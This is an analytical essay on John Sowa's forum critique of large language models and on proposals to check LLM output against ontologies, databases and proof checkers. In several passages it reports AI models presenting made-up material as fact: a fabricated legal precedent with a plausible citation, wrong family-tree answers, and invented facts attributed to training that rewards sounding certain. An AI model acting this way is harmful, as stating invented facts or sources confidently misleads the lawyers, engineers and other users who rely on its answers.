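# John F. Sowa's critique of large language models on the Ontolog forum, 2023–2024

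## Who John Sowa is and what he was arguing about

John F. Sowa (born 1940) is an American computer scientist who invented conceptual graphs, a way of drawing logical statements as diagrams. From late 2022 he wrote many posts and gave several talks about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. In his online talk *Without Ontology LLMs are Clueless* (2024), Sowa said that LLMs are excellent for translation and useful for search, but unreliable when they generate something new. He argued that they produce guesses they cannot check, and that they will not by themselves lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He proposed combining them with older methods based on logic and stored facts.

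### From IBM to Permion

Sowa studied mathematics at MIT and Harvard and spent thirty years in research and development at IBM. In 1976 he published his first paper on conceptual graphs, which he proposed as an interface to databases. Sowa recalled in *Responses to Five Questions on Signs and Meaning* (2009) that two years after that paper he came across a Scientific American column about existential graphs, a diagram notation for logic by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), and immediately noticed their resemblance to his own graphs. In his book *Conceptual Structures* (1984) he rebuilt the logic of conceptual graphs on Peirce's, and he has been reading Peirce ever since. Much of the vocabulary in his later argument about LLMs comes from Peirce.

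Researchers on language and AI were then split between "neats", who wanted formal logic, and "scruffies", who wrote ad hoc programs to cope with ordinary speech. Sowa wanted one notation that could be strict enough for the neats or loose enough for the scruffies. In the 2009 essay he described a reasoning program that starts from a vague guess and tightens the constraints step by step until it has a precise solution. His later recommendation for LLMs was close to this, so he had the basic idea before ChatGPT.

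After IBM he co-founded VivoMind with Arun Majumdar, and his web page, *John F. Sowa*, lists two further start-ups, Kyndi and GraphStax. By February 2024 his title slide listed him as a Fellow of Permion, where Majumdar was building a hybrid system that joined an LLM to symbolic methods. The approach Sowa recommended to the forum was also his company's product.

### The Ontolog forum

Ontolog is a publicly archived mailing list for people who build and use ontologies. It also runs online talks and an annual Ontology Summit, which it started with NIST, the US standards institute, according to Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 Fall Series*. Members discuss a theme on the list and in hour-long video calls on Wednesdays, and the organizers then condense the results into a communiqué. In autumn 2023 the theme was ontologies and LLMs. Andrea Westerinen and Mike Bennett chaired the series, and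 the speakers included Deborah McGuinness, a Rensselaer professor who works on knowledge representation.

The participants in Mihai Nadin's thread *consciousness* (2023), which soon turned to LLMs, give a fair idea of the forum's membership. Kingsley Idehen runs the database company OpenLink Software. Ricardo Sanz heads a laboratory for autonomous systems in Madrid. Stefan Decker directs a German research institute with 500 people. Alex Shkotin was studying how LLMs work and posted what he learned. Sowa was a longtime participant, and the forum's page about him, *John Sowa*, lists talks from 2007 and 2010. Although members like these make their living from logic and structured data, several of the most active did not side with him against LLMs, and their debate in October 2023 produced some of the best objections to his arguments.

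### Ontologies and conceptual graphs

In computing, an ontology is a formal statement of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations and rules that hold among them. For family trees, a very small one might read:

- Person is a class. Woman and Man are classes within Person.
- parentOf is a relation from one Person to another.
- Rule: if x is parentOf y, and y is parentOf z, then x is grandparentOf z.

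Adding facts such as "Elizabeth Bowes-Lyon is parentOf Elizabeth II" and "Elizabeth II is parentOf Charles" creates a small knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. A program that applies the rule to these facts will conclude that Elizabeth Bowes-Lyon is a grandparent of Charles.

Idehen tried almost exactly this on GPT in April 2023, in Azamat Abdoullaev's thread *When will we achieve Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. Sowa had just written there that GPT's design ruled out any reasoning that could evaluate its results, with or without an ontology. Idehen replied that an ontology can supply context for GPT, and posted an experiment with data about the British royal family. Asked for the grandchildren of Elizabeth Bowes-Lyon, GPT correctly listed Charles, Anne, Andrew and Edward but left out Princess Margaret's two children. It then withdrew the names later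 in the same answer. Idehen told GPT that parentOf is transitive, which means that a parent's parent also counts as a parent. GPT then listed William, Harry and four of their cousins, who are all great-grandchildren.

Sowa replied that a good system would have considered such things from the beginning. But he wrongly accepted that Idehen had got the information he wanted. The three-line ontology above yields none of those six names, so a mechanical check would have caught the error both experts missed. This example supports Sowa's case better than the ones he usually gave. It is also awkward for him, because a person supplied the hint about transitivity, which was bad ontology (it makes a grandmother her grandchild's mother).

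A conceptual graph puts a single statement into a form that a program can reason with. Square brackets hold things and round brackets hold relations, so "A cat is on a mat" becomes:

[Cat] → (On) → [Mat]

A bracket without a name stands for "some". In first-order logic, the standard formal logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", the same statement is ∃x ∃y (Cat(x) ∧ Mat(y) ∧ On(x, y)), which means there is an x and a y such that x is a cat, y is a mat and x is on y. In *No difference between a data ontology and a world ontology* (2023), Sowa showed the forum a more practical example, a sentence in controlled English about which program variable holds the amount of a payment, with its translation into a graph below.

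Sowa (1992) wrote in a survey of the field that the notation was meant to have "a direct mapping to and from natural languages". It does for controlled sentences like the one about the payment, but ordinary prose has to be translated first. In the 2009 essay, Sowa wrote that after forty years of work on formal semantics, no program could translate one page of an ordinary textbook into logic. Anyone who wants to use logic to check an LLM's prose has to solve this translation problem first.

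### How an LLM writes, and Peirce's beans

An LLM works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens (pieces that only roughly resemble syllables, as Shkotin explained in Nadin's thread) and turns each token into numbers. The network takes in all the tokens so far and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The network is deterministic, but answers vary because the program picks tokens partly at random. No step in this basic loop checks the text against the facts. The answers are often right because true statements are often probable. A false statement that fits the pattern can be just as fluent, and people call it a hallucination if it is presented as fact.

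Sowa first described LLMs differently. In *What GPT-3 "thinks" of GPT-3* (2022), ten days after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that GPT-3 only searched for information, compiled it and turned it into a well-written summary. He wanted it to attach footnotes with links. This misdescribed the mechanism, because GPT-3 did not look anything up. Jon Awbrey pointed to the symptom the next day when he wrote that, according to discussions on other forums, it was as capable of making up sources as facts. By July 2024 Sowa had a description that fits the loop much better. In *ChatGPT is BS* (2024), he wrote that LLMs generate guesses whose truth is unknown, and that the technical name for such guesses is abductions.

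The term "abduction" comes from Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of reasoning and illustrated them in 1878 with three statements about beans: (1) all the beans from this bag are white, (2) these beans are from this bag, and (3) these beans are white. Deduction goes from (1) and (2) to (3), which must be true if they are. Induction goes from (2) and (3) to (1). Someone draws a few beans from the bag, sees that they are white, and concludes that all the beans in it are, though one black bean would refute this. Abduction, which Peirce still called "hypothesis" in 1878, goes from (1) and (3) to (2). A man finds a handful of white beans on a table, then a bag that holds only white beans, and infers that the handful came from the bag. This would explain the beans on the table, but they may have come from somewhere else. He can test this guess by deducing what else would have to be true, such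 as the bag being a handful short, and checking.

Above all, Sowa demands that people treat whatever an LLM generates like the guess about the handful. The comparison is loose, because Peirce's abduction begins with a fact that needs explaining, and GPT's list of the Queen Mother's grandchildren did not explain anything. But an LLM's output, like the result of an abduction, remains a guess until somebody has tested it.

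### Judging a theory by its limits

On 9 October 2023, Sowa replied in Nadin's thread to forum members who had defended LLMs. He asked them to look for the limits of what they had built, as he had done with his own work, and said he was not asking anyone to stop their research.

The first was the last chapter of *Conceptual Structures* (Sowa 1984). *Limits of Conceptualization* begins, "No theory is fully understood until its limitations are recognized", and lists what conceptual graphs cannot do. The main problem is that the world is continuous and concepts are discrete. An oil company could not merge its geological and accounting databases because they defined "oil well" differently. The rules of chess can be stated exactly, since they began as concepts in somebody's mind, but no set of concepts completely describes a carved wooden chess piece. Any system of concepts is an approximation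 for some purpose and leaves out things that matter for another. One friendly reviewer was surprised to find a final chapter that refuted the rest of the book. Sowa replied that it refuted nothing and only listed the work that remained.

In the same chapter he imagined a machine called Superclerk, with an encyclopedia of information, a higher IQ score than any human being, and less creativity than a two-year-old. It would write excellent form letters and boring novels, and be good at finding inconsistencies in plans that people gave it. This was a reasonable forecast for a machine built on logic. By his account, the LLMs he criticized forty years later were nearly the opposite, fluent on almost any subject but bad at noticing their own contradictions.

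Sowa wrote in the October post that many of the limits in that chapter also apply to LLMs, above all the limits of describing a continuous world with a finite vocabulary. This complaint is different from the one about unchecked guesses, though the two often appear together in his posts. An ontology can help with checking, but it can't do much about the finite vocabulary because it is itself a set of discrete concepts.

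His second example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand. It is the largest trial of symbolic AI, the kind built on explicit rules, logic and stored facts, which Sowa also calls GOFAI, "good old-fashioned AI". By 1995, the project had taken a person-century of work and held about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms (Lenat, *CYC*, 1995). Sowa had reviewed the book about it in *D. B. Lenat and R. V. Guha, Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems* (1993). As Sowa tells it, Lenat found his review the most accurate of those in the journal and also the most frustrating, because it listed all the problems Cyc had not yet solved. Lenat still recommended him for the committee that evaluated Cyc for the US Department of Defense in 2004. The committee wanted Cyc's research to be documented and made public, and commercial applications to pay for most of its further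 development.

Sowa counts the outcome as a success because applications went on funding Cyc for another nineteen years. Liu is much harsher in *Cyc*, an essay in the form of an obituary, writing that after 40 years, 30 million rules and 200 million dollars, there was still no evidence of general intelligence. Both accounts can be right, since a project can fund itself and still miss its original goal. But Sowa's plan for LLMs relies on handwritten rules, and Liu's numbers are a reason for caution about how much such rules can achieve.

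In the same post he complained that many, perhaps all, of the people working on LLMs never ask about limitations. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had mentioned none in a television interview. The complaint was too sweeping, since Sowa himself had told the forum six days earlier that some of the breaking points of LLMs were already published as hallucinations.

### The main posts and talks

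Sowa kept to his position well after the period covered here. As late as October 2025, in *The AI Bubble* (2025), he called the return on investment in LLMs "underwhelmingly bad". The posts and talks that matter most for his critique are these:

- 10 December 2022: Sowa writes that GPT-3 does no reasoning or evaluation and should cite its sources.
- 11 April 2023: in Abdoullaev's thread he calls GPT by itself "a toy" and rules out AGI in the 21st century.
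- 31 May 2023: Sowa and Majumdar give a talk and a demonstration to 40 attendees, Ontolog Forum's *Evaluating and Reasoning with and about GPT* (2023).
- 26 July 2023: GPT cannot even check whether it is lying to itself, he writes in *The Oxford Handbook of Lying* (2023).
- 5 September 2023: in Shkotin's thread *FYI:Gartner is allways interesting* (2023) he agrees with the research firm Gartner that generative AI is at the peak of inflated expectations.
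- 2 October 2023: in Nadin's thread he says nobody has shown that LLMs suit any mission-critical application, his term for a use in which failure would be a financial or human disaster.
- 9 October 2023: he presents "Limits of Conceptualization" and the Cyc review as his models for criticizing LLMs.
- 8 November 2023: Sowa and Majumdar speak on "LLMs, ontologies, and formal systems" in the Ontolog Forum series.
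- 28 February 2024: he gives the talk *Without Ontology LLMs are Clueless* at the Ontology Summit.
- 4 July 2024: in *ChatGPT is BS* he repeats that nobody should trust an LLM's guesses without further testing and deduction.

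## Testing what a language model says against an ontology

Sowa gave his argument for testing its fullest form on 28 February 2024, at the Ontology Summit. According to Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 Foundations and Architectures* (2024), he spoke right after the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose title was "No AGI (and no Trustworthy AI) without Neurosymbolic AI". Sowa opened with a picture from 1900 of a classroom in the year 2000. Someone dumps books into a machine and turns a crank, and knowledge is supposed to flow out through wires. He called LLMs remarkably similar to this joke, and then argued in three steps:

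1. Anything an LLM finds or generates is an abduction, in other words a hypothesis.
2. An abduction must be tested by deduction.
3. An ontology of the subject is the basis for the test.

The third step presumably follows because an ontology supplies the premises that deduction needs. Sowa's first example was banking. Banks exchange messages in a shared, generic vocabulary, but no two have identical detailed ontologies, and results must be right to a fraction of a cent. So each bank must interpret and verify every message by its own definitions for each type of account. His second example, prompted by Boeing's troubles at the time, was aircraft. Generic words for parts of a plane mean different things on different aircraft models, so he wanted engineers to verify an LLM's output against the ontology for the specific aircraft model, and even for the individual plane. He concluded that 99% certainty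 is unacceptable, since "nobody will fly a plane that has a 1% chance of crashing".

This is right about the stakes, but a 1% chance of a wrong answer need not mean a 1% chance of a crash, because engineers routinely put independent checks behind imperfect parts. If an LLM is wrong once in a hundred answers, and a check catches 99 of every 100 errors, only one answer in 10,000 is both wrong and undetected. Sowa proposes using an ontology as such a check, so the value of his proposal depends on how many errors the ontology catches.

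Nobody asked about that in the written questions after the talk. Janet Singer asked how big a mistake it had been to plan a "semantic web" without pragmatics, the study of how context and purpose affect meaning. Todd Schneider asked whether images count as symbols, and Phil Jackson asked about the mental models of people blind from birth. Marco Neumann came closest when he suggested that the aim of generative AI is mostly verisimilitude, the appearance of truth, and that this may be enough in a world where people get most of their experience through media. If he is right, many users will never use the test. Marcus had to leave early, but wrote that he was "very sympathetic to most of what John said".

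### The invented precedent

Sowa's own example of a disaster was a lawyer who used an LLM to find precedents. It invented one, with a citation that looked legitimate, and the opposing lawyer found that the citation was false. A small ontology of legal cases shows what deduction could have done here:

- Every Case has two parties, a court, a year and a citation.
- Every citation names a volume of law reports and a page.
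- Rule: no court decides a case before the court exists.

A program with these rules would reject a ruling from 1850 by a court founded in 1891. But an invented case with a real court, a possible year and a well-formed citation satisfies all the rules, so the program can't deduce a contradiction from them. Exposing the case requires a list of real decisions and the assumption that the list is complete, because in standard logic a case missing from the list may still exist. The deduction is then simple, and the opposing lawyer in effect made it by looking the case up.

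So the example on Sowa's slide is a counterexample to the claim in his abstract that a good ontology makes it possible to detect "errors, hallucinations, and deliberate lies". Lies are especially hard to detect this way, because a competent liar chooses details that fit. Sowa took a more careful position in July 2024, in *ChatG)T is BS* (the bracket is a typo). He wrote that an ontology can catch obvious hallucinations, but by itself is "insufficient to detect incorrect details that happen to be in the ...". He recommended a database for simple factual questions and logical deduction for more complex ones.

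### Why the models make things up

That thread grew out of a post of 4 July 2024, in which Sowa recommended the article "ChatGPT is bullshit" by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech by someone who is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is and hides it. They argue that LLMs are indifferent in this way. Sowa agreed, and said the article emphasized his own point about untested guesses.

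The next day he gave two reasons for the problem. LLMs take in huge amounts of both true and false text and have no method for telling them apart. They also keep no record of their sources, so they cannot use a source's reliability as a clue. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) adds a third reason. A model that cannot recall a fact will often invent one, because "I don't know" is rare in its training text and because developers train models to be helpful and to sound certain. Developers may therefore be able to train a model to say "I don't know" more often, even if it still has no record of its sources.

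How often current models get facts wrong depends heavily on whether they can look things up. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, asked seven models 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 4.9% exactly right from memory and 95.6% right when it could query the database. Few people could answer such questions from memory either, so the low score doesn't show how often the model hallucinates in general. The improvement came from access to records, with no ontology in the prompt.

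Sowa returned to the question of sources in February 2025, when he wrote that humans can tell you where they got their information. Dan Brickley, a developer of web vocabularies, replied "Not me!" and said he couldn't do it for "99.x%" of what he knew. Sowa (2025) conceded most of this, but wrote that he could still say roughly where he had first met a given food, and that when a source is important he remembers it or can find it on his computer. He said ChatGPT was one of the few computer systems that could provide no information about its sources. Brickley was right about people. Sowa's better argument was that symbolic systems can identify their sources far better than people can, so there is no reason to settle for the human standard. His complaint about ChatGPT was already partly out of date, because by then ChatGPT could search the web and link to the pages it used. The complaint applied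 only to what it produced from its training.

### Whether "abduction" is the right word

Floridi and colleagues would object to the first step of Sowa's argument. They distinguish weak abduction, which means coming up with a hypothesis, from strong abduction, which means choosing the best one. In their view LLMs do neither, though they appear to do both, and they describe LLMs as having a stochastic core and an abductive appearance. For example, an LLM asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thick oil, then conclude that the battery is the most likely cause. On their account, the model is continuing text the way people usually continue explanations, and it ends with a verdict because such explanations usually do.

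Sowa's rule still holds despite this objection, since a guess needs testing however it was produced. But he loses a reason to take the guess seriously in the first place, because an LLM's answer may have no support beyond its resemblance to what people write.

The second step has a bigger gap, because "tested by deduction" leaves out observation. As with Peirce's beans, somebody has to check whether what was deduced is true. If the lawyer's precedent is real, a volume of law reports must contain it, but somebody has to open the volume to see whether it does.

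### A study that Sowa welcomed

In May 2024 Sowa found what he took to be a working example of his proposal in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), by Dean Allemang and Juan Sequeda of data.world, a company that sells this kind of system. They gave GPT-4 an insurance ontology and a question in English, and asked it to write a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs.

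Suppose the question asks for all the policies that an agent sold. The ontology states that the relation soldByAgent runs from a Policy to an Agent, but GPT-4 writes a query in which it runs from an Agent to a Policy. A fixed rule, with no LLM involved, detects the mismatch and fills in an English template that explains it. The program then sends GPT-4 the faulty query and the explanation and asks for a rewrite. If the query still fails after three repairs, the system reports that it doesn't know. The results, next to those from the pair's earlier work on the same benchmark, were:

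| System | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 queries the SQL database directly | 16.7% | – | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 queries a knowledge graph | 54.2% | – | 45.8% |
| The same, with check and repair | 72.6% | 8% | 19.4% |

This is a large improvement, but the final system was still wrong on 21% of the questions it answered (19.4 out of 92), and on about a third of those where both the question and the database were complex. By the standard of the February talk, that error rate is far too high for a bank.

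The system checks only the query, before running it. Sowa (2024), in *Future directions for ontology*, wrongly described it as checking GPT-4's answers until they agreed with the ontology and the database. He thought 100% correct answers were probably unattainable, but hoped that more and better ontology and reasoning would turn the remaining 20% into "I don't know".

That now looks unlikely. Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a query that should answer "Who founded Dublin?" but returns the people born there. It passes every check because all its types are correct. They examined 3,383 real queries from their seven models to measure how common this is. The ontology published by UniProt's own curators flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the right ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. They also planted faults in correct queries. The ontology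 caught 3.1% of the faults made by replacing an item with another of the same type, and none of the 245 that changed the query's meaning, for example by asking for a maximum instead of a minimum. These are the incorrect details in the correct category that Sowa had conceded in July 2024.

They also ran Allemang and Sequeda's printed rules on the same answers. Together, the eight rules flagged about 90% of the right answers and about 90% of the wrong ones, probably because two of the rules forbid answers that consist of raw identifiers, which are normal in UniProt. The other six did somewhat better than chance, flagging 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of right ones.

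Sowa could reply that he asked for a *good* ontology. UniProt's is flawed as a checker because it declares one property to be a floating-point number although all 139 of its values are integers. A better fit between ontology and data would reduce the false alarms. It would do little about the missed errors, since asking for a maximum is valid under the ontology even when the question calls for a minimum. Two annotators reviewed a sample of the wrong answers that no check had flagged and found almost none that such a check could have caught, even with a correct ontology.

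The ontology check does not use the question. A second LLM that read the question along with the query and the answer caught 40.3% of the wrong answers, with about the same rate of false alarms as the ontology check. This is awkward for Sowa, who wrote in July 2024 that people had tried to use LLMs to find and remove false data and had "failed, miserably". But when the models retried the answers that the second LLM had flagged, they fixed 40 and spoiled 83, whereas retries after the ontology check's flags fixed 28 and spoiled 5.

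### The childless person

Sowa stated his rule most strictly in June 2024, in reply to a survey of ways to give LLMs extra knowledge. He objected that in the survey's designs an LLM assembles the final answer. In *FYI(art):Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2024), he wrote that when a task needs absolute precision, logic, mathematics and computer science "must be the final step". He still allowed LLMs to translate between languages, including formal ones, and considered translation their most reliable use.

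Alex Shkotin tested that exception by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a formal axiom which states that a childless person is a person who is not anybody's parent. The model restated it correctly in technical terms, but then wrongly explained in plain English that a childless person "does not have any parents". Shkotin concluded that LLM translations are mostly correct but sometimes unexpectedly wrong, and that they need revision before anyone bases a decision on them.

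This is a serious problem for the rule, because if a precise system works out an answer in logic and an LLM turns it into English for the user, the LLM is the final step. Sowa proposed a remedy he called an "echo". The system translates the user's sentence into its internal notation, translates the result back into the user's language, and asks, "Is this what you mean?" He pointed out that people can't always rely on human translators either.

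An echo will catch many mistakes, but it is less reliable if an LLM does both translations. A model that confuses parents with children when it translates English into a formula may confuse them again when it translates the formula back, and the user will then approve a sentence that looks right although the formula is wrong. In Shkotin's case, the user would instead reject a correct formula. A program that uses fixed rules to turn formulas into stilted but exact English would avoid both errors, though the user would still have to read the echo carefully. Sowa designed conceptual graphs for this kind of mapping.

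### Gödel, and provers that do not stop

In July 2024, Steve Wartik asked whether Kurt Gödel had proved that a perfect logic machine is impossible. Sowa answered that Gödel's theorem is irrelevant for all practical purposes. He wrote that it shows certain very complex propositions in first-order logic are undecidable, and that only logicians who have studied the proof can write one. He cited Lenat's report that nobody had written an undecidable statement in over a thousand person-years of work on Cyc.

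David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, disputed this reading of the theorem. He said Gödel's proposition amounts to "this statement cannot be proved", and any logic that can represent arithmetic can represent it. Sowa answered that first-order logic cannot express such a sentence because it cannot refer to statements.

Poole was right. Gödel's key step was to assign numbers to formulas and proofs, so that an ordinary sentence about numbers can also describe what a set of axioms can prove. His 1931 incompleteness theorem concerns theories, such as the usual first-order axioms of arithmetic. If such a theory is consistent and a program can list its axioms, some sentence in its language can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Gödel had shown shortly before that first-order logic itself is complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of first-order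 axioms can be proved from them.

Sowa was probably right that incompleteness is rarely a problem for a working ontology, but another result matters more for his proposal. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from given axioms. A good prover will eventually find a proof if the statement follows, but it may never stop if the statement doesn't. Suppose the axioms state that Ann is a person, that every person has a parent who is a person, and that a person's ancestors include their parents and their parents' ancestors. It doesn't follow that somebody is their own ancestor, because the line of ancestors could go back forever. But a simple prover trying to prove it may keep generating Ann's parent, that parent's parent and so on, without ever stopping.

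In June 2024 Sowa had claimed that a system based on symbolic AI would never produce garbage: "If it can't solve a problem, it will say so." This is true if the prover has a time limit, because it can then report that it found no proof in, say, ten minutes. But the user can't tell from that report whether the statement is false or its proof is just long. Guaranteeing a definite yes or no every time requires a restricted logic. Some versions of OWL, the standard web ontology language, are restricted for this reason, and Sowa called the restriction "a terrible mistake". Poole agreed, because a program may still take far too long on a problem that it can always decide.

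### Proofs that a program checks

The best support for Sowa's rule since 2024 has come from software verification, where proof checkers are the last step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses of LLMs because hallucinations don't matter when a small, separate program rejects any invalid proof and the LLM has to try again. Checking also avoids the problem of provers that do not stop, since a checker only goes through a finished proof line by line.

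This worked on a large scale in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Within stated limits, they rule out crashes and memory errors, which is the kind of certainty Sowa demanded for aircraft.

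Sowa, however, wanted symbolic methods to do the reasoning and test the LLM's guesses. Here the LLM also writes the deduction, and the symbolic program only verifies it. There is no ontology of the subject beyond a formal model of the machine and a statement of what the code must not do.

The guarantee holds only for that model and that statement. It covers 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor with Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying what to prove. The difficulty of specifying varies a great deal between subjects. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced a computer-checked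 proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians could read the theorem in one line and see that it was the right one. A bank's rules for each type of account are much longer, and if whoever writes them down confuses "childless" with "parentless", the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing.

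## Whether language models can reason or lead to general intelligence

Sowa wanted logic to check what LLMs produce because he thought LLMs could not check it themselves. In May 2024, in the thread about Allemang and Sequeda's paper, he wrote that LLMs can find and apply methods of reasoning but "are unable to do their own reasoning to evaluate" what they generate. In another post, he conceded that LLMs apply certain patterns of deduction, and that the results are usually correct if the source data is a single consistent set of statements.

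It is hard to say where applying a method of reasoning ends and reasoning begins. A student who solves an equation also applies a method from a textbook, and we would normally call that reasoning. Sowa's posts offer no test that separates the two, but they do contain three claims that can be tested:

- LLMs only retrieve. In Shkotin's thread *FYI:Thought Cloning* (2023), Sowa wrote that all they can do is "record, save, and imitate".
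- LLMs fail when a problem differs even slightly from the ones in their training text.
- LLMs cannot judge their own answers. In April 2023 he wrote in Abdoullaev's thread that GPT's design makes this impossible.

One of these can be false while another is true, and Sowa often moved between them within a single post.

### Exam scores and altered puzzles

In October 2023, forum member Stephen Young mocked Sowa's demand for perfection by writing that his 17-year-old, who had scored only 94% in a maths exam, would obviously never amount to anything. Sowa answered in Nadin's thread that LLMs match the best humans on tests "because they cheat". He said they have access to a huge amount of material about tests, and make stupid mistakes on routine questions when they can't find an answer or a method.

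Sowa had a point, because a high exam score may only measure memory if the questions and answers are in the training text. But "cheat" wrongly suggests that the model has the web open during the exam, and the model may have learned methods from old exams that work on new ones. Testers can check this by giving it questions that nobody has answered before.

An easier test is to alter a familiar question. In July 2024, James Davenport shared a Financial Times article with the forum. By his account, ChatGPT could solve famous puzzles such as Monty Hall because it had seen the solutions, but it could not solve "alpha-converted variants". In logic, alpha-conversion means renaming variables, which leaves the meaning unchanged.

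In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three. Replacing the doors with boxes and the car with a ring doesn't change the answer, so a solver that gets the original right but fails this version probably memorized the wording. But if the host opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. A solver that still answers "two thirds" has recognized the puzzle but missed the change.

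Sowa replied that ChatGPT can seem like a genius when it finds a suitable method in its data, but can be horribly wrong when the method needs a simple transformation. He concluded that a system that can't do simple reasoning and generalization "can never be truly intelligent". "Never" is too strong, because the article was evidence about ChatGPT in mid-2024, and Anatoly Levenchuk had already warned him in October 2023 that LLMs were changing very fast.

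Peter Smith, who writes logic textbooks, gave better evidence in a June 2024 blog post. He had asked ChatGPT for very elementary proofs in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. It produced what looked like proofs but were mostly garbled or question-begging at crucial points, like the work of "a weak C-grade student". One would expect such failures from imitation without understanding. Sowa commented that LLMs get an A+ if they are lucky enough to find the answer in their data, and are lucky to earn a C otherwise.

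Lyle Anderson reported a better experience in July 2024. He told the forum that he and ChatGPT had worked through a calculation about the age of the universe, and that with some guidance it reached an answer he could verify. This is limited evidence that ChatGPT can reason, because it is unclear how much of the reasoning came from the guidance.

### A map inside the network

Two days after Sowa's remark about cheating, Alex Shkotin posted a review of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT. They wanted to know whether a network that only learns to predict text also learns where places are and when things happened. To find out, they used probes. They gave a model the name of a place and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Then they fitted a linear formula of this kind:

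latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, and the w's and b are constants fitted to places with known locations. If the formula also works for places not used in the fitting, the network contains information about location in a fairly simple form.

The probes worked for both space and time and across different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks, and they were fairly robust to changes in the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons (units of the network) that were highly sensitive to location or date. They concluded that predicting the next token is enough to learn a literal map of the world if the model and its training data are large enough.

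Sowa dismissed the paper in Nadin's thread, arguing that text from the web is full of places and dates, so a system designed for translation would certainly find some way of relating them. He also objected to the whole approach, saying that neuroscientists have to probe the brain because nobody knows how it works in detail, but that people who build a system just as opaque give others reason to doubt their competence. Young replied that this early work should be judged as science rather than engineering, and that science is largely the study of opaque constructions. Shkotin agreed and pointed out that the code and data were public.

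Sowa's first argument hardly seems to be an objection. A network that turns sentences about cities into coordinates has done more than store the sentences. His complaint about opacity is a fair criticism of the people who build LLMs, but opacity is also a good reason for others to probe the models.

The paper's own discussion section, which Sowa posted to the forum, contains a better objection. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that their models had trouble answering basic questions about space and time without reasoning in several steps, and that they had barely begun to study how the models use these maps. A network might encode the latitudes of Paris and Rome and still fail to identify which city is further north. So the paper provides good evidence against pure retrieval, but little evidence about reasoning.

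### The 10% argument

On 8 October 2023 Sowa tried a more general argument, from the number of neurons in the human brain:

| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of the cerebral cortex | 8 billion | 9% |
| Right half of the cerebral cortex | 8 billion | 9% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 81% |

He assigned language to the left half and inferred that LLMs address only 10% of the brain's activity. Six days earlier he had made the bolder claim that methods that simulate the cortex, as he thought LLMs do, cannot do the most complex logic and mathematics. His reason was that, in his view, there is strong evidence that the cerebellum is essential for complex mathematics.

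Doug Foxvog objected that most of the left half of the brain has nothing to do with language either, because it handles movement, touch and vision. Sowa accepted this. It means that the 10% never measured language, although the even smaller share left for language might seem to help his case. Young objected that the right half has a significant role in understanding language, which researchers had known since the 1950s. He added that LLMs also handle images, and that a limited understanding of one black box is a poor basis for judging another.

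Young's last point seems right, and an article Sowa had recommended at the start of the same thread supports it. The article describes a man who survived despite being born without a cerebellum, and so without four fifths of a normal brain's neurons. The argument also assumes that a model trained on language can learn only what the language areas do, but people use their whole brains to write about geometry, music and engineering, and some of that thinking ends up in the text.

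One part of Sowa's argument is worth keeping. He pointed out that nobody can ski down a mountain or thread a needle while talking themselves through every detail. In his February 2024 slides, he asked how much of human intelligence is lost when it is mapped to LLMs, given that written language is isolated from perception, feeling and action. That is a good question, but counting neurons can't answer it.

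### Theorems that nobody had proved

Mathematics provides the questions without known answers that the argument about cheating called for. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

where "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. If all the equations can be true together, a solution is easy to find: pick a value for one variable, and the equations fix the others connected to it. The conjecture says that if only 99% of them can be true together, then even finding values that satisfy 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems thought to have none.

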